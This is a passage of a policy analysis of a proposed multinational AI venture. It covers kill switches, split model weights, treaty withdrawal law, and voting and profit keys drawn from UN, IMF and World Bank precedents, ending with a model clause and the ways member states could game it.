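MacAskill's plan is meant to make seizure less rewarding. It keeps half of the computing power outside the United States and gives the leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches that can shut down the data centres.

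MacAskill proposes putting half of the venture's data centres in the United States, to make the project acceptable to Washington and because electricity is generally cheaper there. If the venture's value depended only on computing power, the United States could take half of that value by seizing those data centres. That is close to the 52% it would own anyway, but seizure would also give it sole control. Putting less than half of the computers on American soil would reduce the temptation to seize them.

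A threat to use the kill switches could be credible, because after a seizure the other founders would have little to lose by turning the machines off. The threat works only if the state that physically controls the building can't disable the switches first. The plan doesn't specify whether one founder could use the switches alone. If one could, New Zealand could threaten to halt the whole venture during an argument over shares, and its bargaining power would depend little on its percentage.

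The plan would also encrypt each model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and give part of them to every founder. Unlocking them would take six of the nine founders, or two thirds. The United States couldn't unlock them alone, but six other founders could do so without it.

MacAskill proposes splitting the weights only if it is technically feasible. Computers running a model need usable weights, so protection at that point depends on the hardware and the people who control it. Split weights also don't stop a departing state from training a replacement. If it has the engineers and chips to do that in a year, denying it the old model sets it back about a year.

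### Would losing trade and chips be enough?

A permanent loss of $50 billion a year, discounted at 5%, is equivalent to losing $1 trillion today. That would be just enough to keep A in the venture when it could get 40% alone. A large economy that relied on its partners' chips could easily lose more.

MacAskill's draft excludes countries that are not in good standing from AI-related trade. Suppliers would have to give up a rich customer to enforce this, and B might prefer to keep selling chips and leave C to bear the cost of the embargo. The threat also weakens once A can make its own chips, which AI could help it learn to do. B and C should therefore not count on being able to penalize A for leaving in twenty years as heavily as they could at founding.

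While the United States remained a member, the others wouldn't have enough votes to punish it. Under the draft, enforcement is a major decision, which needs two thirds of the votes, and the other owners combined would have at most 48%. They could still act as separate governments, outside the organisation. If the United States left, the remaining members could perhaps declare that it wasn't in good standing, but the draft has no rules for withdrawal or for what would happen to the American votes.

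### Who could amend the key in MacAskill's plan?

The plan's summary and draft treaty give different rules for major decisions. The summary requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The draft treaty, which counts amendments as major decisions, requires only two thirds of the votes.

The difference matters because the United States might have two thirds by itself, depending on whether the total includes the companies' non-voting equity or unsold equity. The plan doesn't specify this. The 10% for countries in good standing might not carry votes either, since the draft gives only members influence over decisions.

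| Equity that counts in a vote | US part of the votes | Who could amend under the draft treaty | Who could amend under the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | The US with owners of another 14.7% | The same, if six founders agree |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | The US alone | The US and any five other founders |
| Founders' equity only | 77.6% | The US alone | The US and any five other founders |

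In the second row, the United States would lose the power to amend the treaty alone once other countries had bought slightly more than 1% of the total equity. In the third, they would have to buy more than 11%. The danger is therefore greatest at the beginning. But the draft doesn't list equity sales as a major decision, so an American majority could sell to companies first and keep its two thirds for longer.

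With that power, the United States could raise its own share without anyone's consent. An IMF member can refuse a cut to its quota, but the draft gives members no such protection. The United States could also block any amendment, so the other founders could not use one to raise their own shares without its agreement. Under the treaty's wording, the key might be fixed for everyone except the United States. Adding the founders' rule from the summary would remove this problem.

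### The law on changed circumstances

International law would do little to keep the members in the venture or to give them new terms. Under Article 62 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980), a party can leave a treaty because circumstances have changed only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis for their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. Members of an AI venture could hardly meet the first condition.

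A's new wealth would probably fail the last test, because it makes A's share less attractive but doesn't change A's duty to pay 30% of a capital call. C would have a better case if its economy had collapsed and it could no longer meet a call. But courts have been strict. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use this rule to leave a dam treaty with Czechoslovakia, although Hungary argued that the project had become less economically viable.

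The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* describes the Vienna Convention's rule on fundamental change of circumstances as well-established customary law that states may use only in exceptional circumstances. Because the rule is customary, it applies even to the United States, which signed the convention but never ratified it. Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) explains that such claims are interpreted narrowly under international law, so most unilateral departures from a treaty are treated as breaches.

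Even a successful claim under Article 62 would only let a state leave or suspend the treaty, not entitle it to a larger share. A also could not normally reject the key and keep the rest of the treaty, because Article 44 allows a state to reject individual clauses only if they were not essential to the other members' consent. Under Article 45, a state can also lose its claim by carrying on as if the treaty were still valid, for example by collecting dividends for years after its circumstances changed.

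If the treaty had no withdrawal clause, as in MacAskill's draft, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would forbid withdrawal unless the founders had meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implied a right to withdraw. Even then, a member would have to give twelve months' notice. If a member claimed that circumstances had changed and others objected, the convention would require negotiation and then conciliation, whose result wouldn't bind either side.

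A state that left might keep its stake. Under Article 70, withdrawal doesn't affect rights a party has already acquired by carrying out the treaty, unless the treaty provides otherwise. A could argue that its 30% is such a right. In the example, it would then have $4 trillion from its own project and 30% of the remaining $3.5 trillion venture, or $5.05 trillion in total. Keeping A in would require an exit cost of $2.05 trillion, about twice the amount needed if A had to give up its shares.

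## Which clauses would keep a key from concentrating wealth?

A cap, a limit on how fast shares may change, or a large weight for population could each stop a GDP key from giving one fast-growing state control. Averaging and the IMF's mild form of compression would do very little. Most clauses that limit a rich member's votes and profits also reduce the capital it must supply, so the other members have to pay more. A treaty can avoid this by using different keys for votes, profits and capital.

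The United Nations has used many of these devices. Its *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) explains the scale of assessments, a formula that divides the UN's regular budget among its 193 members, mainly by income. The scale determines only what each member pays, since every member has one vote in the General Assembly. A ceiling in the scale therefore helps the richest member by limiting its payments, whereas a ceiling on votes or profits would restrain that member.

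The table applies each clause separately to the three-member example in year 20, when the plain GDP key gives A 63%, B 25% and C 12%. Each member counts as one state, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Clause | Formula | A / B / C | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | Nobody above 40%; the others divide A's excess in proportion to their shares | 40 / 41 / 19 | Intelsat's board; UN ceiling | B ends up above the cap |
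| Mild compression | GDP to the power 0.95 | 62 / 26 / 12 | IMF | Hardly any effect |
| Strong compression | GDP to the power 0.5 | 48 / 31 / 21 | None at this strength | Favours small states, even rich ones |
| Collar | At most two points up or down at each of four reviews | 38 / 40 / 22 | World Bank in 2018; UN until 2000 | Shares fall far behind the economy |
| Averaging | Mean of shares over three and six past years | 55 / 30 / 14 | UN | Only a delay |
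| Population | Half GDP, half population | 34 / 30 / 36 | ECB | A starts with 17.5%, not 30% |
| Excluding the venture | GDP minus the venture's own output | 63 / 25 / 12, instead of 66 / 23 / 11 | None found | Misses growth that the venture causes elsewhere |
| Reserved pool | 10% set aside, half split equally and half by population | 59 / 26 / 15 | MacAskill's plan | Too small to prevent A's majority |
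| Protected member | C keeps 25%; A and B divide the rest by GDP | 53 / 22 / 25 | World Bank | B loses share as well as A |
| Basic votes | 5.55% split equally, the rest by GDP | 61 / 26 / 13 | World Bank, IMF | A gets an equal part too |
| Separate keys | Capital by income; votes and profits by other rules | 63 / 25 / 12 for capital only | UN | A may refuse to pay without control |

### Caps move the bill as well as the votes

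Under the 40% cap, A gives up 23 points; B receives 16 and C receives 7. B then has 41%, which exceeds the cap. If the secretariat applies the cap again to B, the result is 40/40/20. Intelsat's treaty avoided this problem by splitting the excess equally, which here would give 40/37/23.

B also has 45% at founding, so a cap on every member would reduce B's share by five points on the first day, while A's share could still grow. The founders could exempt shares that began above the cap, or set the cap at 45%.

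A cap causes a larger problem when the venture calls for capital. If it calls for $1 trillion in year 20, every member pays 3.1% of its yearly income under the plain GDP key. If the cap applies to capital as well as votes, A pays 2.0% of its income, while B and C each pay 5.1%.

Under the rules the United Nations adopted for 2025–2027, no member pays more than 22% of the regular budget. Only the United States benefits from this ceiling. Based on data available in June 2024, it shifted 3.3% of the budget, or about $103 million a year, from the United States to other members.

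Floors can also help or hurt, depending on whether they apply to votes or payments. The UN's minimum payment is 0.001% of the budget, which came to $31,509 in 2024. On the 2024 data, it raised the bills of 14 countries, six of them among the least developed. A minimum percentage of votes, by contrast, would protect such countries. The UN also caps the bills of the least developed countries at 0.01% of the budget, a limit that applied to eight of the 45.

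### How strong would compression have to be?

Colodenco and colleagues propose strengthening the IMF's compression by lowering the power from 0.95 to 0.903 or 0.905. A power of 0.9 would still leave A with 60%. A would lose its majority in year 20 only if the power fell to about 0.55, which is much stronger compression than the IMF's.

Strong compression also rewards members for splitting up. Suppose B is a union of two equal states. Under a power of 0.5, B gets 31% as one member, but its two halves get 39% together if they join separately. A's share falls from 48% to 43% and C's from 21% to 18%, although nobody's economy has changed. A treaty with strong compression would need to specify who counts as a member, and the European Union's governments would have a good reason to join one by one.

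### Collars, and why the UN dropped its own

A two-point collar lets A's share rise by two points at each review, from 30% to 38% after four. B and C must together lose the same two points each time, so the treaty needs a rule for dividing the loss between them. The rule assumed in the table moves every member the same fraction of the way towards its calculated share, with the largest move set at two points.

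By year 20, A's actual share is 25 points below its calculated share. Even if all three economies grew at the same rate from then on, closing the gap would take another 13 reviews, or 65 years. A tight collar therefore has nearly the same effect as fixing the shares.

A collar can also limit relative changes. Vestergaard and Wade report that no country lost more than 5% of its existing share in the World Bank's 2018 realignment. The limit protected 24 countries, including Saudi Arabia and Belgium. Applying it to B and C at each review would give 43/37/20 in year 20. A relative limit suits a venture with many small members better than a limit in points. A member with 1.5% of the shares could lose all of them under a two-point collar, but would keep at least 1.425% under the 5% relative limit.

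The UN tried for years to choose between these methods. In a 1981 report, its committee responsible for the scale compared percentage limits, limits in percentage points and combinations of the two, but members couldn't agree on what counted as an excessive change. The IMF's Diriyah Principles also leave this open, warning against excessive change without giving a number.

From 1986 to 1998 the UN used a "scheme of limits" on how far a member's bill could rise or fall from one scale to the next. The General Assembly then phased it out because it was complicated and created distortions of its own, and by the 2001–2003 scale it had no effect. The UN's contributions committee agreed in 2024 that the method should not include a scheme of limits, and the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions* lists the same conclusion from the committee's June 2025 session.

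In the example, applying the collar to capital calls would produce this distortion. B would pay 40% of each call in year 20 with 25% of the income, because the collar would have kept down the bill of the member whose income had grown most. The UN's experience is therefore a strong argument against a collar on capital duties. It is a much weaker argument against one on votes and profits, where the clause is meant to hold back the fastest-growing member.

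Vestergaard and Wade want a limit of the opposite kind for the World Bank. By 2030, no member's actual share could be more than 20% above or below its calculated share. This would help China, whose actual share is far below what the Bank's formula gives it. In the example it would help A, whose share would have to be at least 50.4% in year 20. If a treaty also had a two-point collar, the two rules would conflict by the second review, when the collar would allow A at most 34% and this limit would require about 37%.

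### Averaging delays the result by a few years

Since 2001, the UN has calculated one scale from the last three years of income data and another from the last six, and averaged the two. The General Assembly chose this as a compromise between members that wanted short periods and those that wanted long ones. The data are also a few years old; the committee prepared for the 2025–2027 scale with figures that ended in 2022.

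With the same averaging and delay, A's share would pass 50% in year 17 instead of year 13. It would be 55% in year 20, roughly its share in year 15 under the plain key. If A's growth continued, its share would still approach 100%.

UN statisticians nevertheless told the committee that the averaging period was the most significant element of the method. That is plausible at the UN, where a currency crisis or an oil boom can distort a single year's figures. Averaging helps remove such noise, which is a different problem from lasting growth.

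Long averaging periods can also hurt a member whose output drops suddenly. If C's output fell by 20% in one year, its six-year average would fall by only about 3%, ignoring earlier growth, and C would keep paying almost as much. Some committee members want shorter periods to help countries hit by war, disaster or disease.

Others have proposed recalculating the UN scale every year instead of every three, which would use newer data and replace large jumps with smaller ones. Many committee members object that bills would become harder to predict and that the General Assembly would have to approve a new scale each year. An automatic key would remove the annual vote, but finance ministries would still have to plan around a bill that changed every year.

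### Counting people as well as output

If population counts for half of the key, A has 34% in year 20 and C has 36%. A's population share stays at 5%, so A could never hold more than 52.5%, even if it produced everything. But the clause doesn't stop growth from shifting ownership, since A's share still almost doubles from 17.5%.

That low starting point is the main obstacle. A would have to accept little more than half the founding share it would get under a GDP key. A smaller weight on population might be easier to negotiate. If population counted for a quarter, A would start with 24% and reach 48.5% in year 20, just short of a majority.

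How well weighting by population works depends on the membership. In MacAskill's founding group, the United States has roughly 60% of the output and about 45% of the people, because the other eight founders are mostly small or medium-sized. A key that weighted population and GDP equally would give it about 52%, the share MacAskill proposes. Population weights would restrain the United States only if the venture admitted populous countries such as India, Indonesia or Nigeria.

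### Leaving out the venture's own income

The example's output figures don't include the venture's own earnings. Suppose the venture earns $3.2 trillion in year 20, and all of it counts as A's output because A hosts the data centres. The GDP key would then give 66/23/11. A clause excluding the venture's output would return the shares to 63/25/12, which removes the extra share A gains by hosting but not the rest of its lead.

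The venture would have to publish separate accounts for each country it worked in, which is feasible for a single organisation. Excluding the growth that its models bring to A's private companies would be much harder, because nobody can observe how those companies would have done without the models.

Gross national income (GNI), which national statisticians already compile, would also remove the hosting bonus, but it credits A with the profits its companies make in B and C. This makes GNI a poor basis for A's votes but a good one for its bills, since A can pay from those profits.

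The UN's committee would in theory prefer gross national disposable income, which adds remittances and other transfers to GNI, but by June 2024 only 65 members had supplied that figure for 2022. If a formula depends on unavailable data, the secretariat has to estimate them, and members could dispute every estimate.

### Reserved pools and protected members

If the three members set aside 10% of the venture as a pool and divided it as MacAskill proposes for countries in good standing, C's share would rise from 12% to 15%. The pool would have to be about 30% of the venture to keep A's share below half in year 20.

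The World Bank instead protects its smallest poor members from dilution. The Development Committee defines this group as all low-income countries, plus lower-middle-income countries that hold less than 0.4% of the shares. According to Vestergaard and Wade, 68 countries' votes stayed the same in 2018, while 29 countries gained and 92 lost.

C wouldn't qualify, even though most of the venture's people live there. Its output per person at founding, about $4,200, is well above the low-income limit of roughly $1,100, and its share is far too large for the other test. The rule suits the World Bank because protecting small members' votes takes little from the large members. Protecting a member with 60% of the population would take much more from the others.

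If the treaty simply guaranteed C its founding 25%, A would have 53% in year 20 and B 22%. Compared with the plain key, A would lose about ten points and B about four. B would therefore give up part of its share to protect C's, after its own had nearly halved. A would still control every decision that needed a simple majority, so C would lose its influence despite keeping its 25%.

### Why a floor should be a percentage

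The World Bank's founders gave every member 250 basic votes, plus votes that depended on its shares. The number of basic votes per member stayed at 250, but the Bank issued more shares whenever it needed capital or realigned members' shareholdings. Basic votes fell from more than 10% of the total to 2.8% before the reforms that started in 2008. Vestergaard and Wade attribute the decline to increases that gave some countries new shares without any new basic votes.

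A venture that kept raising capital could repeat this within a few years, without anyone amending the treaty or voting to weaken the small members. Suppose it starts with 85 votes from shares and five basic votes for each of its three members, so basic votes make up 15% of the total. If it triples its shares to pay for a larger training run, basic votes fall to 5.6% of the total. If it triples them again, basic votes fall to 1.9%.

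At the IMF, basic votes started at 11.3% of total votes. They rose to about 16% in the late 1950s, because new members arrived with their own basic votes and there was no general increase in quotas. Later quota increases reduced them to about 2%. The IMF and the World Bank have since fixed basic votes at 5.502% and 5.55% of total votes, respectively, so issuing shares no longer reduces their percentage.

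Basic votes have a large effect for small members. Colodenco and colleagues give the example of Namibia, which has 0.04% of IMF quotas but 0.07% of the votes. The effect is slight in a venture with three members, because A also gets a third of the basic votes. Basic votes would have to make up 44% of all votes to keep A's share of the total below half in year 20. They also don't depend on poverty or population, so Luxembourg gets as many as Ethiopia.

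The percentage can be hard to raise later. An attempt to raise it to 8% failed in the World Bank's 2025 review. Vestergaard and Wade suggest making 5.55% the minimum in the Bank's treaty and letting the directors set a higher figure without another amendment.

### Different keys for votes, profits and capital

Most of the clauses above have a drawback because one percentage is used for several purposes. According to the preamble to the IMF's Diriyah Principles, a member's quota determines what it must contribute, most of its votes, its access to loans and its share of any new reserve assets. A poor country needs a small required contribution and large access to loans, which it can't get if the same percentage sets both. Colodenco and colleagues recommend considering separating these roles and basing access to money on income and vulnerability.

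Forethought notes that, after 1973, Intelsat gave each country one vote in its assembly of governments but used shares to determine who sat on its board. An AI venture could likewise use equal votes for questions such as whether to release a dangerous model, and weighted votes for budgets.

For capital, the UN's scale is a useful model because it counts income per person as well as total income. A member whose income per person is below the average gets a discount:

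discount = 80% × (average income per person − the member's) ÷ average income per person

Members with above-average output per person pay for the discounts. In year 20 of the example, the average is about $32,000. C has $6,200, so it gets a 65% discount, and B has $23,200, so it gets 22%. The key for capital becomes 76/20/4 for A, B and C. A $1 trillion capital call would take 3.8% of A's income, 2.4% of B's and 1.1% of C's.

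The average rises as A grows, which insures B against falling behind. At founding, B is richer than average and pays a surcharge. By year 11 it is below average and gets a discount, although its people are much better off than they were. Some members of the UN committee would prefer a threshold that rises only with inflation. They point out that about a third of the relief goes to 51 upper-middle-income countries.

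The adjustment jumps awkwardly at the threshold. B would supply 40% of a capital call in year 10, including its surcharge, but 35% a year later. On a $1 trillion call, B would save $56 billion by slipping from just above the average to just below it.

A clause could direct part of the profits to members that fall behind. For example, four fifths could be divided by the founding shares, and one fifth among members whose share of combined GDP had fallen since founding, in proportion to their populations. In year 20 this gives a split of 24/43/33. This is closer to insurance than fixed shares are, and it preserves most of each member's original claim.

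### Would the members that pay most accept less control?

If A supplies 63% of the capital but gets 24% of the profits, it will want more votes or will stop paying. Governments of rich countries reason the same way about the World Bank. One of the Bank's executive directors asked Vestergaard and Wade, "Since when do the customers control a bank?"

Payment can be separated from control, as it is at the UN, but the separation is not stable by itself. The United States has long been the UN's largest contributor but has only one vote in the General Assembly. In 1985 Congress decided to cut the American contribution from 25% to 20% of the budget unless members received votes on budgetary matters in proportion to their payments. The next year, the General Assembly agreed to seek consensus on the budget, which gave large contributors an informal veto. Congress later made payment of American arrears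 depend on a lower ceiling on any one member's share of the budget, and members reduced the ceiling from 25% to 22%.

Members also disagree about how generous the UN's discounts should be. Countries above the income threshold now pay roughly 30% more than their share of world income. Some committee members proposed limiting this excess to 20% or 30%, and others answered that a limit would take back the relief meant for poor countries. A 20% limit would lower A's bill in the example only from 76% to 75.6% of the call, but it would matter more if the members made the discounts larger.

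One reply to A is that suppliers of capital often accept money instead of votes. The World Bank raises most of what it lends by selling bonds, whose buyers get interest but no say in its policy. An AI venture could similarly pay a fixed return on all the capital members supply before it divides the remaining profits. A would then earn more if it contributed more, and its votes could stay the same.

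A could also fairly claim the right to decide how much of its own money to risk. The treaty could require each capital call to have the consent of members that would supply at least half of the money. In year 20 A could then block a call, but it couldn't decide alone how the venture used money already paid in.

It isn't obvious who pays, either. When World Bank members agreed to count donations to the Bank's fund for poor countries, borrowing countries asked that the interest they had paid on loans count too. Vestergaard and Wade report that most shareholders refused. C could make a similar case if its hospitals and companies were among the venture's largest customers.

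These replies work only while A would lose a good deal by leaving.

### A model clause

The following clause combines the devices that work best in the example. It is an illustration, and the numbers would be open to negotiation.

1. Votes start at the founding shares. Every five years, the secretariat calculates each member's share of combined GDP, averaged over three years and excluding the venture's own output. All members' votes move the same fraction of the way towards these shares, and no member's votes move by more than two percentage points.
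2. No member's votes fall below four fifths of its founding percentage, except to make room for new members, which together may hold at most 17% of the votes.
3. Members supply each capital call in proportion to their current GNI. A call needs the consent of members that would supply at least half of it.
4. Profits first pay members 12% a year on the capital they have supplied. Four fifths of the remainder follows founding shares. One fifth goes to members whose share of combined GDP has fallen since founding, in proportion to population.
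5. New figures take effect after ninety days unless members with more than 80% of the votes object. Amending this clause requires every member's consent.

To apply the clause to year 20, suppose the venture makes $3.2 trillion in profit and members have supplied $10 trillion of capital, 55% of it from A, 30% from B and 15% from C. The 12% return is what investments in A earned in the earlier example.

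| Year 20 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 38% | 40% | 22% |
| Part of a new $1 trillion call ($ billion) | 630 | 254 | 116 |
| Return on capital supplied ($ billion) | 660 | 360 | 180 |
| Part of the remaining profit ($ billion) | 480 | 867 | 653 |
| Total profit ($ billion) | 1,140 | 1,227 | 833 |
| Total profit as a percentage of own income | 5.6 | 15.1 | 22.4 |

A gets 36% of the profits. That is much less than the 63% it would get under a GDP key, but $180 billion a year more than under fixed founding shares, because the clause pays A for supplying extra capital. C also gets slightly more than under fixed shares, and B gets less. If A could get 40% of the venture's value by leaving, as in the earlier bargaining example, an exit cost of about 4% of the value would be enough to keep it in, compared with 10% if it held a fixed 30%.

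The minimum votes also cap A at 44% unless new members join, because B can't fall below 36% or C below 20%. If A gained two points per review, it would reach that cap in year 35.

Under the fifth paragraph, a recalculation goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, whereas the IMF needs a large majority to approve one. B and C never have enough votes to block A's gains. If C were growing fast instead, A and B couldn't block its gains either, because they would need more than 80% of the votes and C always has at least 20% while membership stays the same.

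The clause has gaps even if no one cheats. In year 20, C's 22% gives it no power over decisions that need two thirds of the votes, just as in years 3 to 12 under the plain GDP key. C's insurance also fails in a bad year. If profits were only $1.2 trillion, the return on capital would use them all up and C would get 15%. If AI raised the normal return on investment to 25%, A would have little reason to supply capital for a promised 12%. The members might do better to link the promised rate to a market index.

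### How members could game it

A gains almost nothing by exaggerating its GDP, since the two-point limit already holds down its votes. It gains much more by understating its GNI, because each percentage point off its share of a $1 trillion call saves $10 billion. It could do this by moving its companies' foreign profits into subsidiaries abroad and leaving them there, if its statisticians didn't count them as national income.

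A member could also delay reporting its data. In June 2024, UN statisticians had to estimate the 2022 GNI of 36 of the UN's 193 members, and later revisions sometimes change members' assessments considerably. The venture could discourage delays by recalculating old bills when final figures arrive and charging interest on the difference.

The tilt towards members that fall behind has a dangerous threshold. C would receive $253 billion of the year-20 profits from that part of the clause if its share of combined GDP were 24.9%, just below its founding 25%, but nothing if its share were 25.1%. C's statisticians could move its share by that much through small choices about how to measure farming or street trade. Phasing the payment in over the first five percentage points of decline would make such small changes worth much less to C.

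A could also gain control by admitting new members. Without the 17% limit on newcomers' combined votes, it might admit several states that depended on it for chips or defence. If they held 20% and everybody else's votes shrank in proportion, A would have 30.4%, and together they would have 50.4%. With the limit, they would have 48.5%. Intelsat's founders also limited newcomers to 17%, though that limit protected the American majority.

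Newcomers could also reduce C's votes below 20%. A and B might then gather enough votes to set aside a recalculation that favoured C. The treaty could prevent this by raising the objection threshold whenever the venture admitted a member.

A's most profitable option might be to take money out of the venture before the profit key applied. If companies in A overcharged the venture by $500 billion a year for electricity and chips, the venture's profits would fall by the same amount. A would lose $120 billion in dividends, but its companies would gain $500 billion. B would lose $217 billion and C $163 billion. According to Forethought, Intelsat awarded contracts in proportion to members' investment only when price and quality were competitive. The venture would need a similar rule and auditors who didn't answer to A.

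Governments could also put pressure on the officials who run the formula. In 2011 the European Union adopted a rule like the fifth paragraph for euro-area countries that break its deficit limits. A fine recommended by the European Commission takes effect unless a qualified majority of governments rejects it. In 2016 the Commission recommended cancelling the fines for Spain and Portugal, so the governments never had to vote to reject them.

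A determined member could stop the process by blocking appointments. Rulings at the World Trade Organization take effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. The United States couldn't block the rulings, so it blocked the appointment of appeal judges until the appeals body stopped working in December 2019. A could do the same to the venture's secretariat if appointing its officials required A's approval. The treaty could keep officials in office until their successors arrived, and name an outside body, such as the UN's statistics division, to calculate the shares if the secretariat did not.
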